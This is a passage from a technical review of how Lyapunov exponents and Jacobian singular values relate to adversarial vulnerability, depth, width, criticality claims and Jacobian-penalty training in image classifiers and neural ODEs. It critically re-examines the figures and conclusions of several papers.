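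Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used singular vectors to look for a single perturbation that changes the predicted class of many images. (This is Ivan Oseledets, not the author of the ergodic theorem.) They combined the Jacobians of a hidden layer at 64 photographs and searched for the direction with the greatest joint growth, using norms suited to a limit on the change to each pixel. They added the result to 50,000 photographs, changing pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In tests on three standard image classifiers, the best perturbation changed the predicted class of 60% of the images for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50.

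The layer with the greatest growth did not give the best attack. The following values are for VGG-19.

| Layer | Largest singular value | Share of images whose class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |

Singular values from different layers are not directly comparable, since layers differ in their units and number of neurons. A large response in an early layer may also have little effect on the network's decision. Khrulkov and Oseledets did see a rough correspondence between singular values and attack success across networks, but they compared only three. ResNet50 had much smaller singular values than the other two, and the best attack on it was the least successful.

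*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) built perturbations from several right singular vectors of the Jacobian from image to logits. The attack had to put up to 30 chosen classes at the top of the ranking in a given order, which is harder than changing one label. On four ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers, it consistently outperformed the previous best method on a measure that combined success rate and perturbation size. The singular vectors therefore span a useful space for attacks in modern networks too, but the stretching direction alone is generally not the best attack.

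### Depth and the susceptibility ratio

Kent measured finite growth directly. The susceptibility ratio of an attack is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change:

ψ = |h(x + δ) − h(x)| / |δ|,

where h is the network and δ the perturbation. For tiny optimal perturbations ψ equals Λ₁, so (1/L) ln ψ is a finite-size counterpart of the maximal exponent. Kent's attacks maximized the output change rather than the chance of an error, and a model's overall ratio is the geometric mean over inputs and attack sizes. For a given model the ratio stayed fairly stable when the attack size changed by three orders of magnitude, which suggests that these perturbations were small enough for a linear description.

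The main experiment used plain convolutional networks with 2 to 64 layers and 32 to 256 channels, where the number of channels corresponds to width. Kent trained them to recognize 101 kinds of food and attacked only test photographs that every trained model had classified correctly. Untrained copies received random noise as input. The ranges below cover the four widths, and the last column gives the logarithm of the ratio divided by the number of layers for the trained networks with 32 channels.

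| Layers | Ratio, untrained | Ratio, trained | ln ψ per layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5–0.7 | 577–610 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 1.3–2.8 | 2,144–2,537 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 92–135 | 2,988–3,257 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 49–96 | 2,046–3,103 | 0.12 |

Going from 2 to 32 trained layers multiplied the total sensitivity by about five, while the rate per layer fell to less than a tenth of its value at 2 layers. Comparing these networks by their exponents would therefore wrongly suggest that the deeper ones were less sensitive. Kent's claim that susceptibility grows significantly with depth holds up to 32 layers, but the ratio falls at 64. Among residual networks the ratio hardly changes: it is 781 for 18 layers, 893 for 101 and 847 for 152.

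The absolute values are large partly because the norm is the root-mean-square size of the entries. If the photographs had 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, this norm would make every ratio about 39 times as large as the Euclidean norm would. That factor is the same for all the models, so it does not affect their ranking.

At an attack size of 0.01, the correlation between a model's susceptibility ratio and its accuracy after the attack was −0.911. The two-layer network had a ratio similar to those of the residual networks and lost accuracy in much the same way. This is good evidence that the ratio can rank similar models trained on the same data. The ratio is not a general measure of vulnerability, because it doesn't account for margins, and rescaling the logits would change it without changing any classification. Each input's margin divided by its own ratio would be a fairer predictor.

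Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018) used Lyapunov exponents to detect tampered images in an earlier study with a similar title, *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbation*. They treated the pixels of an image as a time series and computed the exponents of that series. These exponents describe the image, so they don't measure how the network amplifies a change.

### Vulnerability without large expansion

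High dimension alone can bring the decision boundary close to an input. In a linear classifier z = w·x with random weights and d inputs, the margin is typically about |w||x|/√d, because w is nearly perpendicular to x. The gradient norm is |w|, so the distance to the boundary is about |x|/√d, whatever the size of w. This is 3.6% of the input's length for 784 pixels and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values. Random noise that long would rarely change the class, because only about 1/√d of it lies along the gradient.

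Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that random convolutional networks for two classes are about as vulnerable. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the class, and for typical inputs its length is of order |x|/√d. The sketch of their proof turns the linear radius into a statement about finite distances. It establishes three facts that hold with high probability:

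- The output is at most a in absolute value.
- The gradient norm at the input is at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

The gradient norm therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout that distance. Following the gradient for a length of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. A linear approximation would give a radius of at most a/C, and the proof doubles this to allow for curvature.

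The third fact relies on an upper bound on each layer's singular values. Limited expansion helps prove that these networks are vulnerable, because it keeps the gradient from changing before the input reaches the boundary. The theorem requires a fixed depth, a smooth activation function and channel counts that do not grow too much from layer to layer. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU. The theorem applies to untrained weights and leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no radius for any particular trained network.

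### Width and robustness

Storm and colleagues suggest that the fading of the ridges may explain why wider networks are more robust against adversarial attacks. They reason that attacks are harder if ridges matter less for how the network represents the data.

The premise that wider networks are more robust comes from networks trained on adversarial examples. According to Wu and colleagues, Madry and colleagues found that a residual network with ten times the usual number of channels was more accurate both with and without attacks. Accuracy under attack counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predictions are stable, meaning that no allowed perturbation changes them. Wu and colleagues examined these two conditions separately. In 34-layer residual networks for small colour photographs, stability fell steadily as width increased, while accuracy on unchanged images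 rose. A network with five times the usual width was slightly more accurate under attack than one with ten times. These networks all trained with the same penalty for unstable predictions, and Wu and colleagues argue that wider networks need a stronger penalty to benefit fully from their width.

Their theoretical explanation also contradicts the suggestion. They use the same theory of very wide networks that describes lazy learning, and conclude that greater width makes the local Lipschitz constant larger. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) show in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that wide, lazily trained networks that provably generalize well are still vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step. For untrained fully connected networks, Daniely and Mehalel cite earlier proofs that small adversarial perturbations exist at any width. In Kent's experiment,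 the number of channels had no clear effect.

A flat exponent map is also no reason to expect a more distant boundary. In the Gaussian example, the probability has a ridge and the logit does not, but both have the same boundary, so distances to it are the same. In the circle experiments of Storm and colleagues, all the trained networks were accurate, so their boundaries must lie close to the same circle, with or without a ridge. The distance from a typical point to the boundary can therefore depend only slightly on network width.

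With images, networks can differ more, because the data do not determine where the boundary lies in most of the 784 or more input directions. Width could change the boundary in those directions and make networks more or less vulnerable. One could test the suggestion by training networks of equal depth and accuracy on both sides of the crossover width and comparing the smallest perturbations that change their predictions. The existing evidence gives little reason to expect the networks without ridges to withstand larger perturbations.

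## The claim that good networks have exponents near zero

The previous sections used the exponent at single inputs, but some researchers average it over many inputs to compare whole networks. They start from an idea in physics and neuroscience that a system processes information best when it is critical, at the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that grows uncontrollably. If this holds for neural networks, good ones should have an average exponent near zero. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025, revised 2026) makes the most extensive case for this claim.

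### A survey of 80 image classifiers

Vock and Meisel used 80 networks from TorchVision, a public library of vision models, all trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The designs date from 2012 to 2022 and include convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers.

The survey uses two measures. One is the maximal exponent from image to output, which Vock and Meisel write as λ₀ and compute as ln Λ₁ divided by the number of modules, m. Modules are the building blocks of a network's code, such as a convolution or an activation function. The other measure is the branching parameter,

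σ = (average absolute value of the outputs) / (average absolute value of the inputs).

Activity shrinks as it passes through the network when σ is below 1 and grows when σ is above 1. The distance from criticality is Σ = |1 − σ|. Vock and Meisel call σ a first approximation because it compares only the two ends of the network.

All 80 exponents were positive. Accuracy rose with the year of publication (a rank correlation of 0.72), while the exponent (−0.46) and Σ (−0.37) fell. Both measures dropped by more than a factor of ten over the decade, and the more accurate networks had lower values of both.

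Vock and Meisel fitted mixed-effects models to separate these effects from the effect of network size. These models are regressions that give each family of architectures its own baseline accuracy. They tried all 15 combinations of four predictors. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy the predictors explain without the family baselines.

| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
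| Exponent | 32% |
| Σ | 30% |
| Exponent and Σ | 51% |
| Number of modules | 20% |
| Number of parameters | 7% |
| Modules and parameters | 16% |
| All four | 61% |

In the model with all four predictors, each had a significant effect. The fitted intercept suggests that the predictors were standardized. If so, accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the exponent. Vock and Meisel conclude that closeness to criticality predicts accuracy independently of size.

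The survey can't show that zero is the best value, because every network in it has an exponent above zero. A rule that less expansion is always better would fit the data equally well. The sign of the exponent also depends on the units of the input. TorchVision's usual preprocessing divides pixel values by their standard deviation, which is roughly 57 grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255. If the input were measured in grey levels instead, Λ₁ would be about 57 times smaller, and every network whose Λ₁ is currently below about 57 would have a negative exponent.

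### Dividing by the number of modules

The formula for the exponent divides by the number of modules, which tends to be larger in newer and more accurate networks. The exponent would therefore fall with year and with accuracy even if all 80 networks had the same Λ₁.

Vock and Meisel checked for this by leaving out the division, and found that Λ₁ itself was also lower in more accurate networks, which the divisor can't explain. They describe Λ₁ as independent of structure, but the supplement to their first version reports a rank correlation of −0.25 between Λ₁ and the number of modules. This correlation is weak, so the number of modules probably doesn't account for the whole relation between Λ₁ and accuracy, but the check doesn't compare networks with equal numbers of modules.

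The mixed-effects models only partly correct for the divisor, because they include m as a linear effect while the exponent varies as 1/m. With Λ₁ fixed at 100, going from 20 to 50 modules lowers the exponent by 0.14, but going from 170 to 200 lowers it by only 0.004. If accuracy also improves quickly with the first modules and then levels off, the exponent will fit that curve better than m does and appear to have a separate effect. Replacing the exponent with ln Λ₁, while keeping m in the models, would avoid this.

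Image size may also contribute. Doubling the number of pixels along each side of a photograph doubles the Euclidean length of a visible change, which halves the measured growth. TorchVision's eight original EfficientNets take images ranging from 224 pixels a side for the smallest network to 600 for the largest. If the survey used those sizes, the largest and most accurate network would have a Λ₁ up to 2.7 times lower from image size alone.

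### Old and new training recipes

Comparing two trained versions of the same architecture removes the problem of the divisor. TorchVision introduced a new training recipe in October 2021 and has since offered a second set of weights for many of its networks. Vock and Meisel found that the new weights raised accuracy by a median of 2.81 percentage points and that Λ₁ and Σ fell in most networks.

The supplement lists 23 such pairs, but the significance tests must have used more. With 23 pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, even if every network improves. The paper reports 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, which is the value for 28 improvements out of 28. The drop in Λ₁ varied widely between networks. The median drop was only 0.27, but the interquartile range was 17.7, so Λ₁ must have fallen by roughly 17 or more in about a quarter of the networks and hardly at all in many others.

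The new recipe changed much more than the exponent. Training lasted 600 epochs instead of 90, and several of the additions directly discourage steep outputs. Label smoothing takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all 1,000 classes. The ideal gap between the correct logit and the others is then ln(0.9001/0.0001), or 9.1, whereas with ordinary labels a larger gap always lowers the loss. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions, and so rewards outputs that change gradually.

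Both can reduce Λ₁ by shrinking the logits. Halving every logit halves Λ₁ and σ without changing any classification. The paired comparison therefore shows that a better recipe also lowered sensitivity, but it gives no reason to think the lower sensitivity caused the better accuracy. Dividing each network's logits by their typical size before computing Λ₁ would show how much of the drop is not due to smaller logits.

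### Training with a target exponent

Vock and Meisel also intervened directly by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_CE + α(λ_target − λ₁)².

L_CE is the cross-entropy, λ_target is the desired exponent and α sets the strength of the penalty. The networks had two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 500 tanh neurons, and were trained on handwritten digits. With cross-entropy alone, the exponent stayed positive for all four weight initialization schemes. Adding the penalty kept it near zero and improved accuracy under every scheme.

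They then varied the target (−0.2, 0 and 0.2) and α (seven values from 0.01 to 500), with five runs for each combination. Accuracy was highest at an exponent of zero, as long as the penalty changed the weights only moderately. This experiment is better evidence than the survey because it includes negative exponents and keeps the architecture fixed.

The gain in accuracy was small. In a regression over the 105 runs, the exponent had an effect of 0.20 percentage points, or 20 of the 10,000 test digits, apparently per standard deviation. The average accuracy was 98.48%. The main text says that the regression used the absolute value of the exponent, but the formula in the supplement uses the exponent itself. Only the absolute value tests for an optimum at zero, because a negative effect of the exponent itself would mean that accuracy keeps rising as the exponent falls, even below zero.

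The best target exponent also depends on the pixel scale. If pixels ranged from 0 to 255 instead of −1 to 1, the best target would be about −1.6, assuming the exponent is averaged over three layers.

The effect was clearer in continual learning, where the networks learned 2,000 tasks one after another. Each task was to tell apart two classes of ImageNet pictures. With ordinary training, accuracy declined from task to task and the exponent became strongly positive. An existing remedy, which keeps resetting neurons that contribute little, prevented the decline and lowered the exponent. The penalty did both equally well without resetting any neurons.

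When Vock and Meisel plotted accuracy against the exponent, the results for the resets and the penalty fell on a single curve. They take this as proof that the exponent controls accuracy. The shared curve is good evidence that limiting expansion helps a network keep learning. But accuracy was not highest at the exponents closest to zero. The strongest penalties brought the exponent nearer to zero and lowered accuracy slightly. The resets and the penalty may also share another effect, such as keeping the weights small, which neither experiment controlled for.

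### A local rule with the opposite result

In August 2026, Vock and Meisel tried to keep networks' exponents near zero without computing them. Their rule uses only the activity of single neurons, defined as the standard deviation of a neuron's value over a batch of images. If a neuron is less active than the average input pixel, the rule increases the magnitude of some of its incoming weights by a fixed step c. If the neuron is more active, the rule decreases their magnitude by c. Applied alone to networks with nine hidden layers, the rule brought σ to 1 and the exponent to 0, whether the initial weights were much too small or much too large.

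The rule lowered accuracy when combined with ordinary training on handwritten digits. Gradient descent alone drove the exponent increasingly positive and gave the most accurate networks. As the step c grew, the exponent stayed closer to zero and accuracy fell steadily.

This contradicts the idea that moving the exponent towards zero is enough to improve a network. It does not show that a low exponent is harmful, because the rule does not use the labels and can undo what the network has learned. At each iteration it changes 1% of the incoming weights of half the neurons. With 1,875 iterations per epoch, an average weight changes about nine times. At the largest step, 0.001, these changes can total up to 0.009 per epoch, compared with an average initial weight of 0.025. Vock and Meisel measured the angle between the two kinds of update and found that they pointed in slightly opposing directions.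 A useful control would apply random changes of the same size that do not alter the exponent. If accuracy fell just as much, the change in the exponent would not be the cause.

The penalty avoids this conflict because gradient descent can adjust the weights to reduce both terms of the loss. The two experiments also used networks of different depth. In both, ordinary training produced accurate digit classifiers with positive exponents.

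### Networks near zero that fail

In one of Vock and Meisel's own experiments, the exponents passed through zero as the model deteriorated. For the revised paper, they studied model collapse, the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. An image generator learned to produce handwritten digits, and each of the next 39 generations learned from the previous one's images. The exponents were slightly positive at first, came close to zero around generations 15 to 25, and then turned negative. From generation 25, a classifier identified the digits in the generated images with only chance accuracy (10%). With the penalty, accuracy was still 94.7% after 40 generations.

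Vock and Meisel conclude that a loss of criticality governs the collapse. But image quality had already declined over the generations in which the exponents approached zero, so an exponent near zero did not indicate a good generator. The later negative exponents are partly another measure of the same failure, because a generator that produces nearly the same image for every input must have a small Jacobian. A penalty that keeps Λ₁ near 1 rules out that outcome by construction.

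Untrained networks provide another counterexample. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2025) studies tanh networks with random weights and thresholds. Even with critical weights, these networks train poorly at large depth unless the thresholds are very small. The growth rate describes how differences between inputs evolve, but signal size can still settle quickly to the same value for every input, which erases information.

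Ghavasieh and colleagues propose a better predictor, susceptibility, which is the rate at which signal strength changes with the weight variance. In networks with 400 layers of 300 neurons, the settings that gave high susceptibility also gave good accuracy on handwritten digits within ten epochs. As the thresholds grew, peak susceptibility and accuracy declined together. They regard finite-time Lyapunov exponents as a coarse, network-wide stand-in for criticality. However, their susceptibility describes a family of random networks, and one can't compute it for a single trained classifier from a library. Tamai and colleagues similarly find that deep networks need critical settings for their initial weights to generalize as well as possible, but that these settings are not sufficient.

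### Does training raise exponents or centre them on zero?

Storm and colleagues found that training centred the exponents on zero, whereas Vock and Meisel found that it pushed them above zero. Their experiments differ in almost every setting.

| | Storm and colleagues | Vock and Meisel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Circle, 2 inputs | Digits, 784 inputs |
| Hidden layers × width | 8 × 50 | 9 × 1,000 |
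| Loss | Squared error | Not named; cross-entropy in 2025 |
| Endpoint | Last hidden layer | Last hidden layer or logits |
| Initial growth rate per layer | −0.1, 0 or 0.1 | About 0.04 or −2.3 |

Width best explains the difference in sign. Storm and colleagues' digit network also had a positive average exponent once it was wide, and a wide network can have one even before training. For nine linear layers with critical Gaussian weights, the infinite-width formula gives an exponent of 0.18. The two studies therefore lead to the same expectation for a network 1,000 neurons wide.

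The loss and the endpoint could explain why the exponent keeps rising during training, which width alone doesn't. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number greater than 1 still lowers the cross-entropy, so training keeps making the logits more sensitive. Squared error with targets of −1 and +1 doesn't keep falling as the outputs grow. Measuring the exponent at the logits also includes the effect of the output weights. If the output layer stretches the leading direction tenfold, the exponent over ten layers is 0.23 higher than without that stretching. The loss can't be the whole explanation, though, because Storm and colleagues' narrow digit network also ended in a softmax layer, and its exponents, measured at the last hidden layer, were very small or negative for typical images.

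The initial weights of Vock and Meisel's networks are uncertain because the methods section gives a range of −0.05 to 0.05, while the caption of the training experiment gives −0.005 to 0.005. The activation function has a slope of 1.14 at zero, so for small signals the first range gives a growth rate of ½ ln 1.09, or 0.04 per layer, which is nearly critical. The second range gives a growth rate of −2.3 per layer. Gradients would then shrink about a hundred-million-fold over eight layers, and the network would hardly start to learn at the stated learning rate. The caption is therefore probably wrong. If it is right, the exponent had to rise for the network to learn anything, so we can learn little from its upward drift about what training does to a well-initialized network.

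Researchers could distinguish between most of these explanations by training the nine-layer network at widths from 20 to 1,000 and recording the exponent at both the last hidden layer and the logits.

### Expansion as an asset

Shuhong Liu and colleagues also found positive exponents in trained networks but drew the opposite conclusion, that expansion is useful. In *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (2024), they measured exponents before and after training in four networks: the five-layer network that classified points in a plane and whose map showed ridges at the boundaries, a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet photographs, an autoencoder for small colour photographs, and BERT-mini, a small language model tested on film reviews.

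| Network | Mean, untrained | Mean, trained | Highest, untrained | Highest, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer classifier | −0.77 | −1.34 | −0.70 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.005 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.079 |
| Autoencoder | −0.21 | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| BERT-mini | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.012 | 0.167 |

In the small classifier, training lowered the average exponent by 0.56 and raised the highest by 1.42, so whether the network became more or less expansive depends on which measure is used. The average is far from zero and doesn't show that there are positive exponents at the boundaries.

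An average over a whole network can also hide differences between its parts. The autoencoder's encoder, which compresses the image, has a mean exponent of −0.09, while its decoder, which rebuilds the image, has a mean of 0.53. In BERT-mini, the average also depends on the length of the test reviews, because reviews with more words had higher exponents in all four main layers.

Liu and colleagues argue that networks use expansion to separate inputs that start close together. To test whether chaos itself helps, they built networks around a fixed dynamical system and trained only a linear layer before it and another after it. In one version, the fixed part was a random network of 500 neurons that they applied repeatedly. Accuracy on handwritten digits held up for more repetitions when the weights were large enough to produce chaos. With smaller weights, it collapsed after several repetitions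 because the differences between images died out.

The best results, however, hardly depended on chaos. The random network reached an average of 98.23% with chaotic weights after two steps, and 98.12% with weights at the boundary of chaos after one step. With the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere, a non-chaotic setting did better than a chaotic one, at 98.17% compared with 98.02%. All the trained Lorenz systems had positive finite-time exponents, including those that settle to a fixed point in the long run, and the most accurate ones had relatively low positive values. These experiments support the claim that the network needs some expansion over the steps it actually takes. That claim is weaker than the claim that chaos is useful, and it is compatible with Vock and Meisel's finding that too much expansion does harm.

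## Suppressing large exponents during training

The maximal exponent is a differentiable function of the weights wherever the largest singular value is distinct from the others, so training can lower it along with the loss. Kuehn and Wöhrer did this for neural ordinary differential equations, using maps of the exponent to decide which part of the network to restrain.

### Networks with continuous depth

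A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces the stack of layers with a rule for the velocity of the state:

dx/dt = f(x, t).

The input is the state at time 0, f is a small neural network, and the state at a final time T goes to an output layer. A computer solves the equation in short steps, most simply by Euler's method:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt f(x(t), t).

A residual network computes each layer's values as x + f(x), which is an Euler step of length 1. A neural ODE is therefore like a residual network with many layers that each change the state only slightly.

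Each Euler step multiplies the Jacobian by I + Δt ∂f/∂x, where I is the identity matrix. Kuehn and Wöhrer used T = 10 and a step of 0.1, so their Jacobian is a product of 100 such factors. If f increases at a rate of 1 along some direction, each step stretches that direction by a factor of 1.1, and the exponent is ln(1.1)/0.1, or 0.953 per unit of time, compared with 1 for the exact solution. Smaller steps and more accurate solvers did not change their results qualitatively.

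They trained two networks on 4,000 points from the two-moons task, using squared error and the targets (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the first network, f has two layers of five tanh neurons each, and its weights don't change over time. In the second, f is a single layer of two tanh neurons that switches to new weights every 2 time units. They avoided the circle task because a flow in the plane is continuous and invertible, so it cannot move a disc and the ring around it to opposite sides of a straight line.

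### Choosing the time window

The exponent of a neural ODE can be computed over any time interval. Kuehn and Wöhrer mapped it over intervals that grow from the start, over separate intervals, and over the time remaining until T.

Over the growing windows [0, t], the first network's exponents were largest when t was small. The curved ridge along the decision boundary took about half the total time to appear. The exponent is a rate, so a high early value does not mean that total growth is greatest early on. A perturbation that grows by a factor of 7.4 in the first 2 time units and then stops growing has an exponent of 1 over [0, 2] but only 0.2 over [0, 10]. The maps do suggest that the fastest stretching happens early.

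The separate windows isolate the effect of each set of weights in the second network. The first set did most of the straightening of the two crescents, by moving points in spirals. The role of the later sets was less clear, and Kuehn and Wöhrer found it hard to see how the five maps combine into the ridge of the whole network. One reason is that the direction that grows most in one window may not grow most in the next.

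The remaining-time windows, from t to T, show the part of the transformation that is left after time t. Their ridge separates states that will end up in different classes, and it straightens as t increases because the output layer can only divide the plane with a straight line. In the first network f does not depend on time, so the map for the last 3 time units is the same as the map for the first 3, and the remaining-time maps are the growing-window maps in reverse order.

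Even over the full time, the ridge and the decision boundary do not coincide exactly. Kuehn and Wöhrer attribute the gap to the output layer, which helps determine the class but is not part of the exponent. For example, suppose a one-dimensional flow maps x to tanh(3x), and the output layer changes the class where this value is 0.2. The ridge is at x = 0, but the boundary is at x = 0.068. Changing the output threshold moves the boundary but not the ridge.

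### Turning the exponent into a penalty

Since the early dynamics stretched inputs fastest, Kuehn and Wöhrer penalized the exponent over an initial window [0, T₁]. They added this term to the loss:

γ × mean of max( λ₁ over [0, T₁], δ ).

The mean is over the training inputs, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not act on inputs whose exponent is already below the threshold δ. Without a threshold, training could keep lowering the loss by driving exponents towards minus infinity. Vock and Meisel's penalty has a different aim, as it also raises exponents below zero.

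With δ = 0.05, the penalty starts once a perturbation grows by more than a factor of 1.11 over 2 time units, or 1.65 over 10. If the program follows the paper's formula without the ½, the threshold is effectively halved and γ doubled.

When the window covered the whole flow (T₁ = 10), exponents in the first network fell almost equally everywhere, but the predictions hardly changed. Trajectories became shorter, and the output layer compensated by placing its classes closer together. The output layer has to compensate to some extent if the network is to keep fitting the data. Suppose two training points of opposite classes are 0.2 apart. Their targets are 2 apart, so the network must stretch the line between them tenfold on average. If the flow stretches it by at most 1.65, the output layer must stretch it by a further factor of at least 6.

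With T₁ = 2, the predictions did change. The band where the network gives both classes a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 became wider, and the ridge around the origin disappeared from the map for the full time. The second network behaved similarly with T₁ = 6. (Kuehn and Wöhrer describe this window as covering two sets of weights, but at 2 time units each it covers three.)

The strength of the penalty also differs between the two windows, because λ₁ is ln Λ₁ divided by T₁. With γ = 2, raising ln Λ₁ by 1 adds 1 to the penalty when T₁ is 2, but only 0.2 when T₁ is 10. The weaker penalty may explain part of the difference in the first network. The second network is better evidence for the role of the window. With γ = 20, the same increase added 3.3 for the early window and 2 for the full one, yet the full window still left the boundary much the same.

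Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that early suppression improves adversarial robustness while maintaining accuracy. Their evidence is a visual comparison of maps and doesn't include accuracy under attack or measured distances to the boundary. The band of uncertainty can widen without the boundary moving. For example, if the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−αr)) at a distance r from the boundary, lowering α from 4 to 2 widens the band from 0.20 to 0.41. A wider band doesn't help a system that always accepts the more probable class, but it does help if someone checks the network's confidence, because a small attack that crosses the boundary is then more likely to end in the uncertain region. Kuehn and Wöhrer give this as one of their aims.

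### Differentiating twice

The penalty requires differentiating first with respect to the input, to get the Jacobian and the exponent, and then with respect to the weights, to find how to lower the exponent. Drucker and LeCun introduced this procedure, called double backpropagation, in the early 1990s to penalize the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

For the maximal exponent, the second derivative has a simple form. If u₁ and v₁ are the leading left and right singular vectors, a small change dJ in the Jacobian changes the logarithm of the expansion by

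d ln Λ₁ = u₁ᵀ (dJ) v₁ / Λ₁.

The changes in u₁ and v₁ have no first-order effect, so a program can find v₁ by power iteration, hold it fixed, and differentiate ln |Jv₁| with respect to the weights.

An early window reduces this extra computation: with T₁ = 2, it covers 20 of the 100 steps, although the ordinary loss still needs all of them. Kuehn and Wöhrer write that the computation for the penalty grows with the square of T₁, which would reduce it to 4% of that for the full window. They report no timings, and 20% is a more realistic estimate, because with automatic differentiation each extra pass takes time proportional to the number of steps. They also suggest using coarser time steps for the penalty than for the loss.

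### Penalties on the size of the Jacobian

Researchers had penalized the Jacobian of ordinary classifiers for years without describing this in terms of Lyapunov exponents. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proposed a penalty on Λ₁² but described the singular value decomposition as too computationally demanding, and used the Frobenius norm instead. The Frobenius norm still required a backward pass for every class, so the paper also proposed a separate penalty on each layer, which took less computation.

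Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, removed the dependence on the number of classes. For C logits and a random unit vector v,

‖J‖²_F = C × average of |vᵀJ|²,

where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm. One random vector per training image gives a noisy estimate, but the noise largely averages out over a batch. (Their formula for the estimate omits the factor C, while their algorithm includes it.) Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small digit classifier and at most about twice as long in their other measurements. The following results are for convolutional networks with the same penalty strength on both tasks.

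| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: ‖J‖_F | Small photographs: accuracy | Small photographs: ‖J‖_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

The penalty reduced the norm about thirtyfold on both tasks. For the seven-layer photograph network, this corresponds to lowering the exponent by about 0.48 per layer. The penalty also lowered that network's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and the most accurate network had the largest norm.

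The penalized networks also resisted attacks better, including one that directly tests the distance to the boundary by searching for the nearest misclassified input. Hoffman and colleagues report that a suitable penalty can typically double this distance before accuracy on clean images suffers much. That gain is far smaller than the thirtyfold drop in the norm, so much of the drop probably reflects smaller logits or flatter outputs near the data. In a single run on ImageNet, the penalty helped against attacks but not visibly against random noise.

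Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, penalized Λ₁ itself. They found that one step of power iteration per batch was accurate enough. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, their penalty gave 96.61% accuracy, compared with 96.39% for the Frobenius penalty, 95.72% for a penalty on each layer's norm, and 94.36% without regularization. Penalizing each layer's norm restricts the network more than necessary, because it also penalizes stretching that misalignment between layers would cancel.

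No penalty was best against every attack. Johansson and colleagues also argue that a larger region around an input does not guarantee robustness, since networks with weight decay had large regions but resisted attacks poorly. However, they measured the regions by sampling points on spheres around each image. In 784 dimensions, the distance to a flat boundary along a random direction is typically tens of times the shortest distance, and sampling many directions only partly reduces this overestimate. Their measurements therefore don't show that distance to the nearest boundary is a poor predictor of robustness.

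Whether training penalizes λ₁, Λ₁ or Λ₁² also affects how strongly the penalty acts on each input. If one input has an expansion of 100 and another has an expansion of 1, lowering the expansion by 1% reduces a penalty on λ₁ by the same amount for both. The reduction is 100 times as large for the first input with a penalty on Λ₁, and 10,000 times as large with a penalty on Λ₁². A squared penalty therefore mostly reduces expansion at the few most sensitive inputs, which are often those closest to a decision boundary.

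### Gradient flossing

Large exponents are not the only problem for recurrent networks. Very negative ones make gradients vanish, so the network can't learn connections over long delays. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, therefore pushes several exponents towards zero from either side, using the penalty

λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ².

The Jacobian here relates one hidden state to a later one, rather than the input to the logits. The algorithm tracks k directions by QR decomposition and backpropagates through the decompositions to obtain the gradient.

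Controlling several exponents matters because a gradient carries little information if only one direction survives. Over t steps, the ratio of the largest to the k-th singular value is about exp((λ₁ − λₖ)t). After 70 steps, this ratio is about 1,100 if the exponents differ by 0.1, but only about 2 if they differ by 0.01.

In one test, networks of 80 neurons had to combine two binary inputs from earlier in a sequence. With ordinary training, accuracy fell to chance when the older input was 40 or more steps back. Networks flossed for 500 epochs before training handled longer delays but still failed at 70 steps. A second round of flossing after 500 epochs of training raised accuracy at 70 steps above 80%. Penalizing the Jacobians of single steps did not give this improvement, which Engelken takes as a sign that the relation between successive Jacobians matters.

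Flossing all the exponents of a large network takes a lot of computation because of the decompositions it requires. Short episodes of flossing are enough, and flossing throughout training can harm performance. The method relies on a link between exponents and gradients that is exact only in the infinite-time limit. Engelken suggests extending it to feedforward networks and transformers.

| Method | What it penalizes | Jacobian | Effect on small exponents |
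|---|---|---|---|
| Kuehn and Wöhrer | λ₁ above δ | Input to time T₁ | None below δ |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Squared Frobenius norm | Input to logits | Lowers them further |
| Johansson and colleagues | Λ₁ | Input to output | Lowers Λ₁ further |
| Engelken | Sum of k squared exponents | Hidden state to later hidden state | Raises negative ones |

### Tests beyond two moons

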